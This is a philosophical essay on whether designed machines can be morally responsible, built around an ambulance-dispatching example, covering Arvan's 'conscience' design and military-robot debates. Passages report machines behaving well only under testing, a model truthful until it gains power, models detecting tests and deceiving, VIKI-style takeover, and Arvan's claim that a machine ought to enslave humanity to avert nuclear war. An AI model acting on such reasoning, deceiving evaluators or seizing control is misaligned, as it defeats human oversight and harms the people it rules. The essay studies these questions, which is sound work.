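The structural view is harder to accept when someone replaces a person's values overnight. De Marco and Cyr discuss Mele's example of Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, who deliberately trained himself to enjoy cruelty and now kills people. When she wakes up, she is surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

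Frankfurt has to say that Sally is responsible. Michael McKenna tries to make this easier to accept by pointing to new parents and religious converts, who sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it but aren't normally excused for what they do afterwards. He also suggests that agents like Sally are responsible for fewer things than agents like Chuck, because Chuck is also responsible for his character. By the same reasoning, the machine might be to blame for the man's death but not for caring about punctuality.

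On the historical view, Sally is not responsible, because she acquired her values in the wrong way. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind an action respond to reasons and also be the agent's own. Secret tampering can prevent it from being the agent's own. Mele likewise holds that responsibility depends partly on how an agent acquired its values.

Fischer denies that the historical view excuses every designed machine. According to Gudmunsen, Fischer thinks the neuroscientists in Case 2 give Plum a way of reasoning that is really Plum's own. Mele and Fischer think tampering differs from design in a way that matters for responsibility, because tampering overrides values the agent already had.

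Fischer argues for this with another story about Ernie. John and Mary conceive him by accident despite using contraception, and thirty years later he does something significant. His responsibility for it surely doesn't depend on whether his parents wanted a baby. Fischer thinks it also wouldn't depend on whether they had hoped for a son who would do exactly this and had timed his conception accordingly. He then replaces the parents with Diana and sees no reason to change the verdict. He accepts that Ernie is like ordinary people and concludes that Ernie can be responsible, as they are. He admits that an opponent could start with Diana and reason in the opposite direction, and he calls the result a stalemate.

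Fischer's position implies that a dispatcher that has cared about punctuality since its first day could be responsible for the man's death. But if an intruder secretly rewrote its values last week, it is in Sally's position. It is hard to say when a machine becomes an agent with values that someone could override. If developers retrain it five times before release, the fifth round might be either the last stage of its design or tampering.

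### Values that a machine cannot give up

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, take a less generous view of robots. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give robots every capacity that moral agency requires, including emotions and critical reflection. They still deny that such robots would be responsible, and they use Mele's account of history to explain why. Their argument has roughly five steps:

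1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, which requires that the values it acts on are authentically its own.
2. A value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent can't shed it and didn't arrange to have it.
3. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, even learn, so engineers must install at least one.
4. The robot can't shed this objective.
5. Therefore, the robot's responsibility is undermined for any action that stems from the objective.

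Gudmunsen objects that Mele and Fischer offer this argument little support, because both expect compatibilists to hold designed agents like Ernie responsible. That's true of Ernie, but Mele stipulates that Ernie's act isn't even partly motivated by values he can't shed. Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent that has values it can't shed from the start, and he regards those values as compelled even though the devil didn't override anything. A robot with a fixed objective is more like the devil's creature than like Ernie.

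Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with the son of a tyrannical soldier. He takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after a few years of killing he begins to have doubts. He gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä wonder whether anyone could imagine a robot doing the same. But they have already assumed that the robots can reflect on their values and adopt the ones they think have the best reasons behind them. Such a robot could presumably change as much as the mercenary did, except that its basic objective would stay the same.

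How far a fixed objective excuses the robot should then depend on what the objective is. If the dispatching machine's objective is punctuality, the man's death results directly from it. If the objective is as general as helping patients, and the machine came to care about punctuality because it wrongly thought this would help them, the objective explains very little of this choice.

People have fixed motives too. Nobody chose to feel hunger or to mind pain, and hardly anyone could stop. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution isn't an agent, because they say that compulsion doesn't require an agent. They could reply that people have enough other motives that they can revise, but a sophisticated machine might too. Their argument therefore seems to excuse agents with rigid values, whether engineers or evolution made them rigid, but it doesn't excuse an agent just for being designed.

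Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) gives a fuller version of the argument, explicitly claiming that products of engineering can't be autonomous in the relevant sense. Humans also owe their characters to genes and upbringing, but Gudmunsen quotes the reply that the kind of determination is what matters. An agent can be autonomous in a deterministic world if its choices result from its own authentic goals. This is a reasonable compatibilist position, but it doesn't explain why a designed agent's goals could never be authentic. Hakli and Mäkelä also argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either, for instance as members of a team with humans, which implies that a machine wouldn't even share responsibility with its supervisor.

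### Designers, parents and evolution

Gudmunsen tries to distinguish designed machines from people by their histories. On this account, designing something means intentionally making or altering it so that it has a function, and that function must explain much of what the thing does. Changing one gene to protect a child from cancer therefore doesn't count as designing the child. Dogs are a borderline case because they have been selectively bred for so long, while all artificial systems are designed.

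Gudmunsen then proposes that an agent is not responsible for an act if another agent's action is the act's "causal source", an idea from the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The causal source is roughly the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to the act. A woman who decides to go home is normally the source of her own journey, because she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. If a kidnapper was going to take her home whatever she decided, he is the source instead.

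This proposal gives a plausible account of parents. They choose to conceive a child, but random and biological processes determine its genes. Their influence on its upbringing may make them the source of some of its habits and tastes. The child is still responsible in general, unless the upbringing resembles indoctrination by a cult. Whether Plum's training in Case 3 excuses him therefore depends on how thorough it was. Evolution doesn't threaten anyone's responsibility on this account, because it isn't an agent.

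Gary Watson and Frankfurt deny that someone's responsibility depends on whether an agent or nature shaped them. De Marco and Cyr describe a case that supports them. Natalie starts out as sweet as Sally was, but an electromagnetic storm changes her values in the same way, and she kills her neighbour. Gudmunsen discusses a similar example of Mele's and accepts that the victim of a natural force can be responsible, but thinks she wouldn't be if somebody had arranged it. It's hard to believe that Natalie's blame depends on whether a stranger caused the storm.

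People may find it easier to excuse a manipulated agent when they can blame the manipulator instead. If so, having developers might make the dispatching machine look less blameworthy than it is. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many people would excuse Natalie too, and nobody manipulated her.

Gudmunsen concludes that design usually removes responsibility, and does so for all existing artificial systems, including those that learn. Letting chance pick a machine's desires from a list wouldn't help, because the designers wrote the list. Generating the desires at random probably wouldn't produce a coherent agent. Even designers who sincerely wanted to make an autonomous agent would fail if they used ordinary methods, because its abilities and limits would all come from them. Gudmunsen prefers to let artificial agents evolve, with as little direction from their designers as possible.

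This verdict seems too strict by Gudmunsen's own test. Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do, whereas the dispatching machine's developers knew at most how often it would make mistakes and had never heard of the man with chest pain. If he had been unconscious, the machine would have sent him the ambulance, even though the developers' earlier choices would have been the same. The machine's comparison of the two calls may therefore be more strongly connected to the decision than anything the developers did. They could still be the source of its concern for punctuality without being the source of the decision.

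### Why companies might be different

People hold companies responsible for harm, even though founders design them and few people think companies are conscious. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether machines can be responsible in the same way. Suppose a company dumps untreated waste in a river to save money. It has procedures for comparing options, plans that represent its goals and policies that define harm. An intelligent machine can have counterparts of all three, so if the company is responsible, the machine appears to be too.

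Courtenage rejects this conclusion because he thinks machines lack control. He allows that an agent can be responsible even if someone secretly limits its options. For example, Tom is to blame for harming his neighbour if he wanted to do it, even if a schemer would have stopped him from doing anything else. But Tom is not to blame if the schemer planted the intention in his mind. Courtenage thinks machines are always excused in this way, because their design determines what they want as well as what they can do. He compares them to victims of what Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control, in which people act on their own desires but someone else has manipulated those desires.

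Courtenage argues that being designed doesn't remove a company's responsibility, because a company consists partly of people whose wills its founders didn't design. Its directors might introduce an environmental policy because they themselves care about rivers. The founders therefore manipulate the company only partially through its design, and he thinks only total manipulation removes responsibility. This argument doesn't carry over to machines, because a machine's developers and users are not parts of it.

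Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from groups' dependence on their members. They think it is unfair to hold a group itself responsible, because it acts only through its members, who control its purposes. They even regard robots as more independent than groups, because a robot can eventually act without continuous human control. Courtenage's comparison therefore needs a further argument to show that the company, and not only its directors, was free to spare the river.

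Courtenage also thinks a machine that rewrote its own code wouldn't free itself, because it would evaluate its original design by standards which that design had given it. He thinks a random element wouldn't help either, since the designers put it there and a random choice isn't an intention. He is probably right about randomness, but his point about standards applies to humans too. When a teenager questions what her parents and teachers taught her, she has to start from standards she learned from them or from someone else. If starting from borrowed standards prevents a machine from ever owning its values, it prevents humans from owning theirs too.

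Courtenage accepts that people can be free enough to be responsible despite the influence of others, and he concedes that the same might be true of some machines. If a robot has only the general goal of making people happy and learns how to do it from happy people, its design might control it weakly enough for it to be responsible, though he doesn't say how weak that control must be. Given this concession, whether being designed excuses a machine depends on how tightly the design controls it.

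### Whether training changes the verdict

Developers who program a machine might write a rule that sets how much punctuality counts. If they train it instead, they reward good results without specifying its values, so it can end up with values that nobody chose. For example, it might learn from the decisions of past dispatchers, who were worried about their targets, to protect the punctuality record, although its developers wanted it to consider only patients' needs.

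Hakli and Mäkelä think learning makes no difference, because engineers still choose the reward that guides it. Gudmunsen agrees, but on the grounds that an agent can undermine another's autonomy without intending to. They are right that training alone doesn't make a value the machine's own, since training that a machine cannot resist can fix a value as firmly as code can. Pereboom's Case 3 involves training, and Plum seems no more responsible there than in Case 2.

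It matters more whether the machine can reconsider the value later. Suppose families complain about several late ambulances, and the machine considers whether punctuality should ever outweigh a patient's need. Pereboom explains that Fischer and Ravizza connect ownership with an agent's reflection on its own agency. But reflection isn't enough, as the case of Sally shows. She reflected on her desire to kill George and approved of it because the psychologists had already replaced the values she checked it against. Developers could similarly build a machine that always approves of its own priorities.

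The machine must therefore be able to reflect and go against its existing values when there is good reason. We could partly test this by giving it strong and weak objections to its concern for punctuality and seeing whether only the strong ones change its mind. If it had heard and understood the strong objections before the night the man died, and could have acted on them, the fact that its developers chose its original values would be a poor excuse for what it did. The excuse would be much better on the machine's first night in service, as it would be for the soldier's son on his first day as a mercenary.

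Developers might want some of a machine's values to be permanent. A dispatcher that can reason its way out of caring about punctuality might also reason its way out of caring about patients. If developers prevent this by making its concern for patients permanent, then on Hakli and Mäkelä's account it would deserve little or no credit for acting on that concern.

De Marco and Cyr discuss a theory that suggests otherwise. On this theory, responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. They test it by reversing Sally's case, so that manipulators give Chuck Sally's kind values and he goes on to do charitable deeds. Some supporters of the theory say that he deserves praise, though many people would give him no credit. If those supporters are right, the machine could deserve credit for the patients it saves out of a permanent concern for them. A permanent concern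 for punctuality could still excuse the machine if that concern left it unable to do the right thing.

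## Arvan's design for a machine with a human-like conscience

Developers who give a machine that dispatches ambulances a concern for patients must also decide how it will interpret that concern. Suppose they tell it to send the only ambulance to the more urgent call. A man's heart stopped twelve minutes ago, and he has a 2% chance of surviving if the ambulance goes to him and no chance if it doesn't. A woman having a bad asthma attack has a 95% chance of surviving with the ambulance and an 80% chance without it. The more urgent call could be the man's, because he is closer to death, or the woman's, because the ambulance would improve her chances more.

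In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, published online in 2018, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that better instructions can't solve this kind of problem. He thinks developers should instead give machines the psychology that produces a human conscience and let them use it more reliably than people do. The paper is the fullest statement of the view that designed cognition, meaning capacities and motives that someone chose and built in, could avoid human moral failures.

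### Three ways to interpret a moral rule

Arvan starts from a trilemma. Developers can fix the meaning of moral terms in advance, let the machine choose among meanings, or let it learn them from human behaviour, and each option has a serious drawback.

If developers fix the meanings, the machine will sometimes act in ways that strike people as inhuman. Arvan's example is Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as a means. A cautious developer might define this as a ban on using physical force against anyone who isn't using force themselves, but then the machine couldn't drag someone off an unsafe bridge. Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because people disagree about which ones to add, and values such as love and friendship may be impossible to write down as rules. A dispatching machine that defines "urgent" as "closest to death" would send the ambulance to whoever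 is closest to death, even if that person's chance of survival were one in a million.

If the machine can choose among meanings, it may rationalise harmful acts. Arvan imagines a psychopath who watches someone he despises drown and tells himself that he hasn't killed anyone. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI, which must not allow humans to come to harm, concludes that it has to enslave them to protect them from their own wars. But permanently ruling out that conclusion would also be unsafe. Arvan believes that a machine ought to enslave humanity for a while if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Machines therefore need some freedom of interpretation, but there is no agreement on how much.

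If the machine learns from what people do, it will learn their cruelty and dishonesty too, and it may practise them more effectively because it is better at prediction than people are. Arvan cites a Microsoft chatbot that made racist and genocidal remarks within a day of its release. A dispatching machine trained on old call records might learn to take callers with certain accents less seriously.

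Many of these examples come from films, which can show that an interpretation is possible but not how likely a machine is to adopt it. The objection to learning is also dated. After initial training, developers now usually train a model on people's judgements of its answers, so it doesn't simply copy the human behaviour in its data. Arvan considered this method only in later work.

### The trilemma in GenEth

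Arvan tests the trilemma on GenEth, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer" that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson described in 2014. The program uses a list of ethically relevant features, such as imminent harm, and a list of duties to maximise or minimise them. It represents each action as a set of scores for how far the action fulfils each duty. People then supply sample cases in which one action is better than another, and the program infers a general principle for comparing any two actions.

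The principle it inferred for driving makes one action better than another if at least one of these is true:

- It scores at least one point higher on staying in lane.
- It scores at least one point higher on preventing a collision.
- It scores at least one point higher on preventing imminent harm.
- It scores at least one point higher on keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point lower on preventing imminent harm.
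- It scores at most one point lower on each of staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

Across 24 multiple-choice questions, GenEth agreed with five ethicists 88% of the time. The Andersons concluded that it had passed an "Ethical Turing Test". Arvan objects that the questions were easy, such as what to do when there is a bale of hay in the driver's lane. He also objects that the test counts disagreements without measuring how bad they are. A machine that matched human judgement 99% of the time would still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% were atrocities. Similarly, the dispatching machine's error rate would be far more alarming if all its errors involved ignoring children who had stopped breathing.

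To show what fixed meanings can lead to, Arvan describes two families, old friends, driving side by side on a motorway. The first family's car, which has GenEth, brakes for the vehicle in front, and a driver behind who is looking at a phone is about to cause a ten-car pile-up that could kill six people. GenEth can prevent this by steering into the other family's car, which would kill the three children in it. Arvan thinks it would almost certainly do so.

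The principle he quotes doesn't clearly have this result. Steering into the other car scores higher on preventing harm, but staying on course scores higher on keeping in lane, and either advantage is enough to make an action better. GenEth would apparently have to rank each action above the other, which makes the principle contradictory rather than ruthless. Arvan is right, though, that the principle gives no weight to the families' friendship or the other driver's negligence.

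Giving GenEth more freedom might not help. It could treat distracted drivers as having given up their right to protection, and then steer into them rather than into other people. Developers could forbid this except where the distracted driver had caused the danger, but lawyers and philosophers have long argued about what counts as the cause of an accident.

### From mental time-travel to conscience

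Most people interpret moral terms flexibly without ever concluding that they should enslave anyone. Arvan attributes this to mental time-travel, the ability to simulate possible pasts and futures and imagine what living through them would be like, including what one might later regret. Other animals can predict events, but in his view they seem only to act on probabilities, without imagining themselves in the future they predict.

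As part of his evidence, Arvan compares different kinds of agent and claims that their moral responsibility varies in direct proportion to their capacity for mental time-travel. Animals seem to have little of this capacity, and people don't hold them responsible. Psychopaths act on impulse and have deficits in brain areas that support it. Children and adolescents, whose brains are still developing in the same areas, often fail to think through what might happen, and people regard them as less responsible than adults.

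These comparisons don't prove much, since the groups differ in many other ways. For example, animals also lack language, and adolescents lack experience. The evidence on psychopaths is ambiguous. Arvan cites a 2016 study by Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, whose title describes psychopathic individuals as people who "exhibit but do not avoid regret". They may be unable to imagine regret in advance, as he supposes, or they may imagine it but not care enough to act differently, in which case a better imagination wouldn't improve their behavior.

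Experiments that change people's capacity for mental time-travel are more informative. Arvan cites studies in which prompting people to think about possible futures led them to save more money and made them less inclined to lie, cheat or sell stolen property. Disrupting mental time-travel with magnetic pulses to the brain had the opposite effect on both kinds of decision. These results suggest that mental time-travel influences how people behave, but they don't show that conscience consists of nothing else.

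In Arvan's view, conscience is largely a fear learned from mistakes. Adolescents take risks such as lying or stealing, and sometimes face unexpected punishment or guilt. They learn to worry about making the same mistake again, and the worry is powerful because people generally mind bad outcomes more than they enjoy good ones.

Arvan gives the example of a shopper who is tempted to steal while the manager is looking away and the security camera seems to be off. A shopper without a conscience considers only what will probably happen and takes the item. A shopper with a conscience worries that the manager might turn round, that the camera might be on, or that she might feel guilty later. She treats these possibilities as sufficient reason not to steal, even if each is unlikely.

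### The problem of possible future selves

The shopper would find the decision easy if she knew that nobody would catch her and that she would never feel guilty. She wants to know what her future self will care about before that future arrives, which is impossible. Arvan calls this the problem of possible future selves, and he claims that morality is the only rational solution. His argument, which he gives in full in his 2016 book *Rightness as Fairness*, runs roughly as follows:

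1. The shopper wants to avoid a choice she will regret, but she doesn't know which of many possible future selves she will become.
2. She can solve this problem only by acting in a way that all of them could rationally endorse when they remember that she faced it.
3. Some of these future selves may care about other people and animals, including the shopkeeper.
4. She must therefore act on principles that take the interests of others into account.

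He derives four such principles, the Four Principles of Fairness:

- Treat avoiding and minimising the coercion of humans and other sentient beings as an ideal.
- Treat helping one another as an ideal.
- When these ideals conflict with each other, or with concerns such as love, friendship and self-interest, seek a compromise through fair negotiation between parties with roughly equal bargaining power.
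- Develop settled dispositions to act on the other three principles.

The second step of the argument is the hardest to accept. One possible future self can't pay her rent and wishes she had stolen a ring. It isn't obvious why she would endorse the decision to leave it, even if she remembers how uncertain her future was. Nor is it obvious why the shopper should try to satisfy every possible self when some are so improbable. Arvan defends the step in his book, but in the paper he asks readers to assume that the account is correct so that he can work out what follows for machines. His prediction that such machines would behave well therefore depends on his argument that prudence leads to fairness.

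### The dispatcher and the six steps

Someone who accepts the four principles still has to interpret words like "harm". According to Arvan, the meanings come from a continuing negotiation in which each agent takes six steps. The dispatching machine could apply them to the word "urgent":

1. *Estimate who is generally motivated by the four principles.* The machine considers doctors, paramedics, patients and local residents. It leaves out a campaigner who wants ambulances to avoid migrant neighbourhoods.
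2. *Treat those people as the moral community.*
3. *Find out which interpretations this community accepts, correcting for unfair differences in bargaining power.* Doctors have written long guidelines on urgency, whereas nobody has asked people with severe asthma, so the machine gives their opinions extra weight. It finds that people accept both "closest to death" and "most likely to benefit", but not "most useful to the economy".
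4. *Choose the best interpretation for the situation from within or near that range.* The machine chooses "most likely to benefit" and sends the ambulance to the woman.
5. *Respond to the community's feedback.* The man dies and his family complain. Many residents agree with them, and the machine starts to give more weight to patients whose hearts have stopped.
6. *Contribute to the community's standard.* The decision becomes one more example of how to use the word "urgent".

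This fairly describes how people often settle the meaning of moral terms. It also explains what was wrong with VIKI, which never considered that its idea of protection would horrify humans. A machine that cared about their reaction, and about whether it would regret its choice, would have reconsidered.

The process is less helpful in an emergency. The machine would have to complete the first three steps before the phone rang, and the feedback in the fifth step comes too late for the man. Arvan discusses a scene in *I, Robot* in which a detective shouts at a robot to save a drowning girl instead of him. The robot ignores him because he is more likely to survive. Arvan thinks it should have let him negotiate. But the detective was offering to give up his own rescue, while the two callers both want the ambulance, so listening to them won't settle who gets it.

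When the community is divided about a driving decision, Arvan would probably have the machine leave the decision to the driver. The dispatching machine has no driver, but it could pass disputed calls to a supervisor. It would then no longer be acting as an artificial moral agent on those calls, because a human would be deciding.

The sixth step raises another difficulty. A human dispatcher adds a few examples a night to the community's standard, but a machine that answered every emergency call in the country would add thousands. People might gradually come to understand "urgent" as the machine applies it, and the machine would then be conforming to a standard that it had largely set.

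### Would more processing power produce better motives?

People already have mental time-travel, but they still lie, steal and twist the meaning of words to suit themselves. Arvan says this is because they use the ability badly. They fail to simulate how things look to others, and they decide on their own what "freedom" or "harm" means instead of accepting publicly negotiated standards. Chess programs already simulate possible outcomes more reliably than people, so he expects a machine with the right motives to use mental time-travel more reliably too, and therefore to negotiate more fairly and depart from social norms less often.

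The comparison with chess is only partly apt. A chess program is given all the rules and the conditions for winning. To predict how the dead man's family will react, a machine needs information about grief and about this family, which extra processing power doesn't supply by itself.

Arvan's own account of conscience raises a deeper problem. If a machine's conscience is a fear of unexpected consequences, better simulation could weaken it. The shopper leaves the item on the shelf because she can't be sure of getting away with it. A machine that could work out whether the camera was on, and when the manager would next turn round, would have less to fear. So would the dispatching machine if it were trying to protect its punctuality record and correctly worked out that nobody would ever review that night's calls.

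Arvan could answer that no machine can predict its whole future, and that a powerful simulator would also think of more ways for things to go wrong. He could add that the machine might foresee feeling guilty, but it would feel guilty about the man only if it already cared about him to some extent, and simulation alone doesn't explain why it would care. A good con artist, for example, imagines his victim's point of view accurately, and the psychopathic dispatcher may also have known exactly how the dead patient's family would feel.

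Arvan accepts part of this. He wants developers to program in the motives as well as the capacity, so that the machine faces the problem of possible future selves. Processing power would then help the machine act on those motives, but would not correct them if the developers had made a mistake.

Fear of regret may also be the wrong kind of motive. Arvan's shopper worries about the manager and the camera, and fear of getting caught is not a moral reason. Arvan would have to answer that fear is only the starting point, and that it leads a rational agent to adopt principles about other people's interests and develop settled dispositions to follow them. That may well happen to some children as they grow up. Whether it would happen to a machine depends again on whether the argument from prudence to fairness succeeds.

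Developers might try to avoid the issue by programming the six steps directly, without giving the machine any fear of regret. Arvan can't rule this out, but he doubts it would work, because he thinks negotiating is rational only for an agent that cares how others might react. He adds that such a program's design would still be based on his account.

Arvan says developers could write mental time-travel into the machine or let the machine learn it. He says this doesn't conflict with his criticism of fixed rules and learning, because he objects only to fixing the moral principles themselves and to learning without mental time-travel. He considers learning the capacity much riskier than programming it, because the machine might develop a form of it unlike ours. He describes no working program for either method, so there is no test result to compare with GenEth's 88%.

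### Whose standards would the machine learn?

Arvan defines the moral community as only those people whose conduct is in principle consistent with the four principles, not simply as the majority. He excludes outright racists because they aim to coerce people of other races, so the machine should ignore their view of what counts as harm. He concludes that his design would counteract biases about race and gender.

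The definition protects the machine from some of a society's worst errors. In a slaveholding society, the moral community would include the slaves and the abolitionists but not the slaveholders. A machine that relied only on the views of the community's members would reach the right conclusion about slavery even if those members were heavily outnumbered.

The machine has to know what coercion is before it can tell who belongs to the community. Arvan considers the objection that the trilemma returns here, since the four principles contain words that need interpreting. He replies that a machine with the right motives and capacities would interpret them as people do "when we do so properly". This reply assumes a standard of proper interpretation, which the machine was supposed to get from the community.

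The first principle covers all sentient beings, yet most people eat animals that farmers have confined and killed. So either most people don't belong to the moral community, or the machine has to accept an interpretation of "coercion" that excludes farm animals. Neither conclusion follows from the six steps.

Errors are harder to correct when decent people share them. Suppose doctors, dispatchers and most residents all treat a drunk caller's chest pain as less urgent than anyone else's. They aren't trying to coerce anybody, so they count as members of the community. Correcting for unequal bargaining power might help, since drunk patients have very little. But the machine would need to recognise that this inequality was unfair, and it would be learning about fairness from the same people. Feedback wouldn't reveal the error either if the families of drunk patients rarely complained.

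Arvan's design also makes moral reform difficult. He wants a machine to regard any radical departure from the community's interpretations as a disaster not worth risking, so he rejects theories that let agents judge for themselves. One of these, multiple-act consequentialism, permits someone to abandon a beneficial group practice if doing so alone would achieve more good than the whole practice does. VIKI could easily claim to meet that condition. But people who first called an accepted practice cruel often horrified their neighbours too. The machine could follow such reformers once enough people agreed with them, but it would hardly ever start a reform itself.

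That may be a sensible restriction on a dispatcher, since few people would want software to introduce a new theory of urgency overnight, even a correct one. But it means the machine would be morally better than humans mainly at keeping to standards that humans had already worked out.

### Three kinds of agent and their control problems

Four years later, Arvan was less confident. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), he divides machines at least as intelligent as humans into three types. He argues that each type brings its own problem of control, and he leaves open which of them would really be moral agents.

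*Inhuman* agents learn or follow moral rules without understanding them in anything like a human way. Arvan's main example is Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine whose only objective is to satisfy people's preferences about their future lives. The machine starts out uncertain about these preferences and infers them from human behaviour. Arvan points out that people have both started wars and tried to stop them, so the machine would find that they want contradictory things. Russell would have it ignore preferences for the suffering of others, but then it has to interpret "suffering", and the same trilemma arises. If it counts every case of screaming and weeping as suffering, it will free convicted criminals and stop parents from sending badly behaved children to their rooms.

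Developers could train such a machine by having people score its decisions. Arvan objects that it might behave well only during testing, much as some children behave well until they leave home for college. He suggests that Russell's machine might conclude that people would be happier in a virtual paradise and put them there for their own good. This suggestion gives too little weight to the uncertainty in Russell's proposal, because a machine that wasn't sure what people wanted would have some reason to ask them first.

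*Better-Human* agents understand morality somewhat as people do, but their developers have corrected for faults such as selfishness, weakness of will and poor reasoning. Removing one fault may magnify another. Arvan's example is Thanos, a film villain who kills half of all living things so that the rest can live sustainably. Thanos has a conscience, and he dismisses objections as selfish attachment to those who happen to be alive. People disagree about how impartial a good person should be, so a machine that seemed saintly to some would seem fanatical to others. A perfectly impartial dispatching machine might never send ambulances to very old patients, because the crews could save more years of life elsewhere.

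Arvan classes his own 2018 design as *Human-Like*, his category for agents with a moral psychology broadly like ours. He repeats his suggestion that machines built this way would behave fairly, but he now describes such accounts of moral psychology as "highly speculative". He also expects Human-Like agents to share human selfishness and weakness of will while having abilities far greater than ours. They would probably be conscious persons with moral rights, in which case complete human control over them would be a kind of slavery.

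The resulting "New Control Problem" is to ensure that neither humans nor machines unjustly dominate the other. If people had an off switch, they could harm the machines without fear of retaliation, and Arvan expects they would. If people had no off switch, the machines might overpower them. He draws on David Hume and John Rawls, who thought justice is realistic only between parties with roughly similar powers. People could try to create that balance by limiting the machines' intelligence or by enhancing their own. But limiting another person's intelligence may itself be unjust, and enhancement could start an arms race.

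These arguments raise a problem for Arvan's earlier design, because he had expected processing power to make a machine with human-like motives more considerate than people are. If the machine also has human selfishness, that power makes it more dangerous, but developers who remove the selfishness get a Better-Human agent and risk producing a fanatic. The design might still work if the fear of regret kept the machine's selfishness in check, but by Arvan's own account it often fails to do so in humans.

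The categories also affect what people would owe a machine that made a mistake. The parity claim applies most naturally to a Human-Like dispatcher, which might also have complaints of its own, such as being made to work every night without having agreed to it.

### Arvan's later doubts about alignment

In January 2025 Arvan published an opinion piece in Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He calls alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, "a fool's errand". He argues that any set of test results is consistent with infinitely many things a language model might have learned. For example, a model that has learned to tell the truth and one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power on a certain date will give the same answers until that date. He concludes that developers can't know how a model has interpreted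 the goals they program in until it misbehaves.

Arvan doesn't mention the 2018 design in this piece, but the argument seems to apply to it as well, at least if developers used a language model to build it. A machine that feared regret would pass the same tests as one that feared regret only until nobody could stop it. Developers could then never confirm that they had given a machine a conscience, even if they had succeeded.

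The argument may also rule out trusting people. All the evidence that a colleague is honest is equally consistent with her being honest only until next week. People still have good reason to trust her, because some explanations of her behaviour are much more plausible than others. Arvan also gives more specific grounds for suspicion in Scientific American, where he says that language models can detect when someone is testing them and sometimes deceive people. These are better reasons for distrust than the infinite number of possibilities, but researchers can investigate these behaviours and perhaps change them.

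Arvan now thinks that adequate alignment is possible only the way people achieve it with each other, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. This is closer to his earlier view than it looks, since he had always thought that punishment helps to teach people a conscience. However, penalties deter only agents that want to avoid them, so developers would still have to give a dispatching machine a motive much like the fear of regret to make it responsive to an inquiry or a fine.

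## Whether designed systems avoid human moral failures

Human dispatchers get angry and tired, have prejudices and make excuses. If engineers choose a machine's capacities and motives, perhaps they can leave these failings out. This hope is older than Arvan's machine, which remains a proposal, and it applies to any designed mind.

Evidence that designed systems avoid human moral failures can be misleading, because studies measure different things. Many test a system's moral judgement, or what it says someone should do. Others test its behaviour, and very few reveal much about its motives. The psychopathic dispatcher, who knows every rule, could get full marks on a test of judgement.

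### Anger, fear and fatigue

The best-known version of the argument is about war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers. He didn't expect them to be perfect, but if they did better than soldiers, fewer civilians would die. *Military robotics and the robotics community’s responsibility*, a 2011 viewpoint article, lists among the advantages that robots can combine information from many more sources than a person can and that they take "fear, anger, frustration" out of killing.

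Arkin also relied on evidence about how soldiers behave. In late 2006, a mental health team working for the US Army's Surgeon General surveyed soldiers and Marines in Iraq. Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* gives the figures that he and others cite:

- About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary.
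- Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.
- Well over a third accepted torture in some circumstances, such as to save a comrade's life.

Ignorance of the rules can't explain much of this. According to *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, over 85% had received training in how to treat non-combatants.

Anger may explain some of the mistreatment, since very angry troops were nearly twice as likely as calm ones to have mistreated someone. But removing anger might prevent less mistreatment than this suggests. If half the troops were very angry and exactly twice as likely as the rest to mistreat people, then about 13% of the angry troops and 7% of the others did so, and removing anger would have lowered the overall rate only from 10% to about 7%. The real effect could be even smaller, because troops who had seen heavy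 combat were also nearly twice as likely to mistreat people, and combat could have caused both the anger and the mistreatment.

The answers about torture also suggest that some of the troops' failings were settled opinions, which a calm person can hold too. A robot wouldn't share these opinions unless someone built them in, but a commander who held them could still give it orders. The 2011 article concedes that armed forces may not want robots that can refuse an order. It also mentions that it is hard to establish who is responsible for a robot's war crimes, and that governments might go to war more readily.

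In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey called for a ban on robots that select and kill targets by themselves. He thought that people misunderstood the limits of robots and artificial intelligence, partly because of myths about them. His point about these limits is a good reply to Arkin. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Being calm doesn't give a robot either ability, so a robot that feels no anger could still mistake a child's toy for a rifle and kill the child.

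Machines have become much better at visual recognition since 2012, so the strength of Sharkey's reply now depends on how particular weapons perform. The survey covered only humans, so it shows that soldiers leave a lot of room for improvement, but not that robots would do better.

The argument is simpler for fatigue because a dispatching machine is in the same condition at five in the morning as at the start of the night. A driverless car likewise never falls asleep at the wheel. The dispatching machine therefore has an advantage over a human dispatcher, but only in avoiding errors caused by tiredness.

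### Bias in moral choices

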